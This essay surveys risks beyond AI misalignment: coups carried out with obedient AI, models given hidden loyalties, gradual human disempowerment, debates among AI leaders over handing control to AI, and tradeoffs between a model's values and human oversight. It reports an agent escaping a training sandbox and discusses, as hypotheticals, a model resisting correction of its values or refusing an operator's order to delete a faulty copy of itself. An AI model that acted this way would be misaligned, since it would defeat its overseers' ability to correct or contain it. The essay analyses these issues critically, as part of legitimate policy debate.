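Controlling AI and keeping criminals from using it wouldn't guarantee a good outcome. The people who control it could use it to seize power, or societies could hand so many decisions to AI that human authority became only a formality. Some measures that make AI easier to control also make it easier to misuse.

### How obedient AI could help people seize power

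Anyone who seizes a country needs many people to obey. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow failed partly because officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A perfectly controlled robot army would have stormed it, and perfectly controlled AI clerks would carry out an illegal order without resigning or telling a newspaper.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several routes to such a takeover in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty, which would remain after an army bought the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup.

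A coup carried out with AI's help is misuse, since the plotters mean to do harm. But filters and bans are meant to stop customers from misusing a model, and these plotters own the model or give orders to its owners. They might not even have to break the law. An elected government that used AI to read everyone's messages could cripple the opposition while still holding elections.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Dispatches' opinion article *AI and Its Discontents* reports that President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared the company a threat to the supply chain and barred it from government contracts. The article adds that other companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to do what Anthropic wouldn't. If so, one company's refusal protects people only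 while its competitors refuse too. Siding with Anthropic is also awkward, because an unelected company was setting limits for an elected government.

AI companies could themselves become too powerful. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he worried about "power imbalances" if AI companies were ever worth $50 trillion. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year.

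OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, say competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. That is plausible while several companies have systems of similar strength. It is less so if AI speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow until nobody else could catch up. Competition between suppliers also doesn't protect citizens whose government buys from all of them.

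### How people could lose influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power even if no machine rebelled and nobody planned a coup. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and workers can strike. If AI does most of the work, fights the wars and makes the films, institutions can function without most people, and their leaders have less reason to care what those people want.

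In a country where AI companies pay most of the taxes, ministers might consult them before changing the law, as they once consulted trade unions. Officials might let AI draft the laws because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes, and voters might ask chatbots what the laws mean. Each step is reasonable, but a voter who dislikes the result would have no labour to withhold and might not find an official who understands the system well enough to change it.

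Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, which brings rules that create more wealth. Voters can normally use the state to correct the economy, but that becomes harder once the state depends on AI for its income and advice.

Competition puts organisations that hold back on AI at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies start out the same size, and one grows 2% a year faster because it lets AI make decisions that its managers used to make. After 35 years it will be twice as large as the other (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2.0). An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" makes a similar point in a post quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), calling betting on AI "the single most important predictor of success" for organisations in recent decades.

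Some people who build AI already expect this future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't want this outcome, but he preferred it to everyone dying. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls the expectation a "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard, he said people share it because they think it's inevitable, not because they think it's good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In the published version, *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) notes that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

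Ball rejects the consensus and has some evidence for his view. He argued that if someone had described today's AI to believers in AI five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But he admitted he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to outperform those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

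Low unemployment is good evidence against a sudden loss of human influence but weaker evidence against a slow one. Kulveit and colleagues predict trouble only after AI can replace most workers, so they would also expect high employment until then. It would be more informative to know how often people overrule AI's decisions, and whether they still can. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari most fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

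Well-aligned AI could slow the process or stop it. A voter's AI adviser might warn her that her influence was shrinking and help her organise with others. Such warnings would be enough only if millions of people could agree to give up some efficiency, a political problem that better alignment doesn't solve.

### Health and wealth as a reply

Optimists reply that people would get a great deal in return. In an earlier essay, Amodei imagined AI bringing enormous advances in biology, economic development and peace. The experts surveyed in 2026 also forecast longer lives and faster growth. Holding AI back to protect human authority would mean that some people die of diseases it could have helped to cure.

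Many panellists in the same Forecasting Research Institute survey doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much against tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in the near term, because poverty and inadequate health systems keep deaths high. So even the gains that optimists expect depend on governments being willing to share them, and people who had lost their influence would find it harder to make governments do so. Some panellists also feared that AI would cause a "crisis in human purpose".

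The median expert on the panel thought an average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress was rapid. Such an increase would mean that AI had become far more useful, but also that people had become far less willing to switch it off.

Making people healthy and wealthy doesn't address the complaint about self-determination. Elon Musk has long said that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. A Labrador may be healthy, well fed and content, but it doesn't choose where it lives. People who care mainly about welfare might accept such a life, but people who care about governing themselves would call it a disaster even if nobody suffered, and better forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

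### What Altman, Wang and Amodei disagree about

In November 2026 the heads of AI at three companies argued publicly about whether people might give up their authority over AI or lose the ability to exercise it. Sam Altman spoke first, at a *New York Times* conference on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he said that he and Greg Brockman agreed it would be a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI, and he warned that this could happen by accident or by design.

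Four days later Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, responded to an Anthropic employee's announcement that Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) also quotes him as saying that society "should not be okay with a 'handover'" to AI. According to *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026), his reason was that research could begin to move faster than people can understand or monitor it.

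*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic believed humanity should give some decisions to superintelligent AI. They argued that once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing to do so would be irrational or even unethical. Their usual example was that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

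Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he thought letting AI govern would be a "terrible idea" but had "mixed" views on letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. Even if AI made public decisions more efficiently, he wrote, society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" in exchange.

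The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Mills quotes several of them. In February 2026 the Anthropic chief said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That month he also argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its enemies used them first. In 2024 he suggested an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, though the criteria might come from human values. He has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

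Most of these remarks fit the distinction Amodei drew, since braking a car isn't governing. The 2024 suggestion fits it badly, because allocating a society's resources is much of what governments do. He presented it as one possible future, not a plan. Mowshowitz, who often criticises him, found his reply consistent with his other public statements.

It is hard to maintain the distinction between AI that does tasks for a government and AI that runs part of it. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to check disability claims against the rules. Checking one claim is a task. But if AI decides every claim in the country and officials approve its decisions without reading them, AI runs part of the government although nobody voted for that. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects more broadly that a company can't claim to respect democracy while building machines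 that replace people, because nobody voted for those either. This objection is harder for Amodei to dismiss by pointing out that voters didn't approve the steam engine in advance, because he expects AI to change society far more than an ordinary invention.

EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) contrasts Altman, who worries that people will consent to a handover of control, with Wang, who worries that they won't be able to prevent one. These two risks call for different remedies. Laws that reserve certain decisions for people would help against a voluntary handover, but would do nothing once people could no longer enforce them.

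This oversimplifies the three men's views, though. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that AI might "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Amodei wants limits on how autonomously AI builds its successors, for much the same reason as Wang. By the end of November, all three had said that people shouldn't give up their authority and that AI might advance too fast for people to exercise it.

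They differ less in what they do than in what they say. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, by which he meant repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. But Anthropic illustrates the similarity in practice as well as any company does. The Straits Times reported that Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code in September and speeding up work on the next model. Gary Marcus supported democratic oversight and added that ordinary people have little say in which dangerous products companies release.

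### Whether good values could make control unnecessary

If AI reliably wanted what was good for people, it might be safe even if nobody could overrule it. This is Hinton's hope for AI that cares about people. Such an AI would also have an advantage over an obedient one, because it would refuse a dictator's order to massacre protesters.

The main objection is that nobody could correct a mistake in the system's values. A system with slightly wrong values might resist any change to them as firmly as one with perfect values, and people might not recognise the error until it had done a lot of harm. People's values have also changed over time. A superintelligence built in 1800 with the values of most governments of the time might still be defending slavery. OpenAI's leaders go further and say that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond control if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted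 in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Control also carries a risk, because the people who hold it may abuse it. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of having disastrously wrong values, and people who keep the ability to correct it would succeed four times out of five. Control then reduces the risk from 5% to 1%, so it is worth having if the chance that the controllers will cause a comparable disaster is less than about 4%. If developers got better at alignment and the chance of wrong values fell to 1%, control would reduce the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, and people would need much less distrust of governments and companies to prefer an AI that nobody commands.

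These invented numbers illustrate why two people who agree about the technology can disagree about control. Someone who trusts alignment research and distrusts rulers has reason to rely on an AI's good values, while someone with the opposite opinions has reason to insist on an off switch. At present, insisting on an off switch seems safer, because developers can't yet verify what a model values and a society can still replace a bad government.

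Most companies aim for both. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid its systems to resist shutdown, pursue unauthorised objectives or behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's own incidents suggest that training doesn't always produce the behaviour companies want.

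Boaz Barak thinks people could stay in control by using aligned AI systems to monitor the others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz notes that this requires a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Brockman has also said that monitoring more capable models will probably need new technology (Сизов, 2026, *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме*).

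Mowshowitz concludes that every plan for superintelligence gives control to AI, is unstable, or leads to something worse. The only alternative he knows of is not to build it. His criticism of the companies is persuasive, since none of them has explained how people would direct something far more capable than themselves. But an agreement not to build superintelligence could also be unstable, because each country and company would be tempted to break it, increasingly so as computers became cheaper.

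### Obedience and refusal

A model that obeys whoever has it is easy to misuse. If thieves copy it, it will follow their orders as readily as it followed its developer's. A model that refuses harmful orders is harder to misuse, but it can also refuse orders from people who are trying to control it. For example, it might refuse an operator's order to delete a faulty copy of itself on the grounds that this would be unethical.

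Developers can reduce the conflict by building systems that may refuse an order to act but never resist an order to stop. If a president ordered an AI security force to fire on a crowd, the system could refuse but still let him switch it off. The refusal would protect the crowd, and people would keep control of the system because they could still shut it down. This works best where stopping is harmless. An AI pilot that stopped in mid-air would kill its passengers, so someone would have to plan a safe way for it to stop.

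If an AI system refused a president's orders, the president could order engineers to retrain it until it obeyed. Anyone who can correct a model's mistaken values can also corrupt its good ones, and no technical design can allow only corrections if people disagree about what is good. Institutions can help a little. A company could require several people from different departments to approve any change to a model's values, and let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties. Then one person couldn't change the model secretly, though a government that controlled the company and its auditors still could.

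Someone also has to decide what a model refuses. In the dispute of February 2026, Anthropic's management decided. If a legislature decided instead, the limits would have more democratic authority, but a majority could remove them. The argument for letting developers decide is much stronger where a government is already escaping democratic control.

### Closed models and slower development

Keeping weights closed limits misuse, at least until open models catch up, but it lets a few companies decide who may use the most powerful systems and on what terms. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) that companies strengthen their position by describing superintelligence as inevitable, because the people building it then appear to be the only ones who can keep everyone safe from it.

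Nobody can take back published weights, but concentrated power may also be hard to reverse. If a company grew as rich as Ball fears, it might be able to block laws that would open its models or break it up. Under one possible compromise, the weights would stay closed, but a public body would set the rules for vetting customers, and the company would need a reason to refuse a hospital or a rival's safety researchers. Davidson and colleagues similarly want several independent groups to have access to powerful capabilities, so that no one group can use them alone.

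A slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but it also gives less careful rivals time to catch up. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and said it did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI therefore wants rules that all the leading companies share. Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't specify in its proposal where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

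Suppose a careful company would run a 5% risk of catastrophe if it built superintelligence now and 3% if it waited a year, while a careless rival would run a 20% risk. Only the first superintelligence matters in this example. If the careful company waits and has a 25% chance of being overtaken, the total risk rises to 7.25%:

0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 20% = 7.25%.

Waiting reduces the risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 12%. For a pessimist who puts the three risks at 90%, 80% and 95%, that threshold rises to about 67%, because she thinks careful developers are hardly safer than careless ones. This is roughly why MIRI worries much less about rivals than Amodei does.

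A slowdown by the leading companies alone would also affect misuse. Criminals would wait longer for stronger models, but makers of open models would have time to catch up. If open models trail closed ones by five months and those companies stop for five months, defenders lose the head start that restricted releases now give them. A slowdown that also covered open models would avoid this, but China would have to agree to it, because most of the best open models come from there.

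The risk from rivals can also become an excuse for not slowing down. Rhodes (2026) complains in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, that the government leaves the pace to the market, and that both say they can't stop because of the race with China. Slow legislation makes the problem worse. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and limits on chip exports weren't enough, and that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country's worth of geniuses in the years Congress takes to act.

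### Measures that help with both dangers

Protecting model weights from theft helps with nearly everything. Criminals and hostile governments can't remove the safeguards from a model they don't have, and an AI system has a harder time copying itself off its developer's computers. Protection also eases the dilemma about rivals, because the leading developer can wait longer if a careless competitor can't steal its model. The exception is concentration of power, since secure weights keep a powerful model in few hands.

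Resilience also helps protect against both misaligned AI and human misuse. A misaligned AI system trying to make a virus would need the same synthetic DNA as a terrorist, so suppliers who screen orders could stop either. Fixing security flaws in software makes it harder for both criminal gangs and escaped AI agents to break in. Tests for hidden goals might reveal both goals that a model developed accidentally in training and a secret loyalty that somebody planted.

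Governments also need to know how much of AI development people still supervise. Mowshowitz writes that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, wants governments to receive reports on how much of this work AI companies have automated. A high figure would be a warning sign that people could lose control of AI, and that a very small group could soon command an enormous artificial workforce.

None of this does much about gradual disempowerment, in which the AI systems work as intended and no criminal is involved. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government, limiting AI's influence where it grows too large, and strengthening institutions that respond to people. For instance, a law might require a human judge to hear every appeal against an automated decision. Such rules would cost money and sometimes lead to worse decisions,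 and voters would have to think they were worth it.

### The main positions compared

A dash means that the person has given no clear answer in the essays, interviews and statements in which they set out the position.

| Holder | Will the effects be good? | Can people keep control? | Can misuse be prevented? | Chief reason | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No, if anyone builds superintelligence soon | Not with present methods | Hardly matters for superintelligence | Developers can't choose an AI system's goals | A worldwide ban |
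| Yampolskiy | — | Not permanently | — | One failure could be fatal, and no system is perfectly safe | Slowing or suspending development |
| Hinton | Declines to predict | Not by outthinking AI | Hard to see how | Power helps with almost any goal | AI that cares about people |
| Lifland | — | Only after many more years of research | — | Safety research will take longer than America's lead lasts | A pause, then an international slowdown |
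| Amodei | Yes, if people make the right choices | Yes, with careful development and more time | Mostly, with good safeguards | The risk depends on developers' choices | Outside testing, waiting periods and power to block models |
| Altman | Yes, if people stay in control | Perhaps not if AI is vastly beyond their understanding | — | Even aligned AI may be uncontrollable | Shared limits on capability |
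| Wang | Possibly, if people gain agency | Hard to imagine if self-improvement has no limits | — | Research may outpace human understanding | Leaving the industry's "default path" |
| Bengio | — | Not yet, for superhuman agents | Not by prevention alone | Agents with goals may seek power | Predictors without goals |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Depends on people and institutions | Yes, if companies invest in it | Partly, mostly by defences outside the model | Capability need not bring power | Resilience and limited permissions |
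| LeCun | No fear of extinction | Yes | Partly, by training models to avoid dangerous answers | Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate | Objectives that systems can't override |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not by default | They could lose it without any revolt | — | Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them | Protecting human influence |
| Mowshowitz | — | No known plan for superintelligence | — | The alternatives to a handover are unstable or worse | Not building superintelligence |
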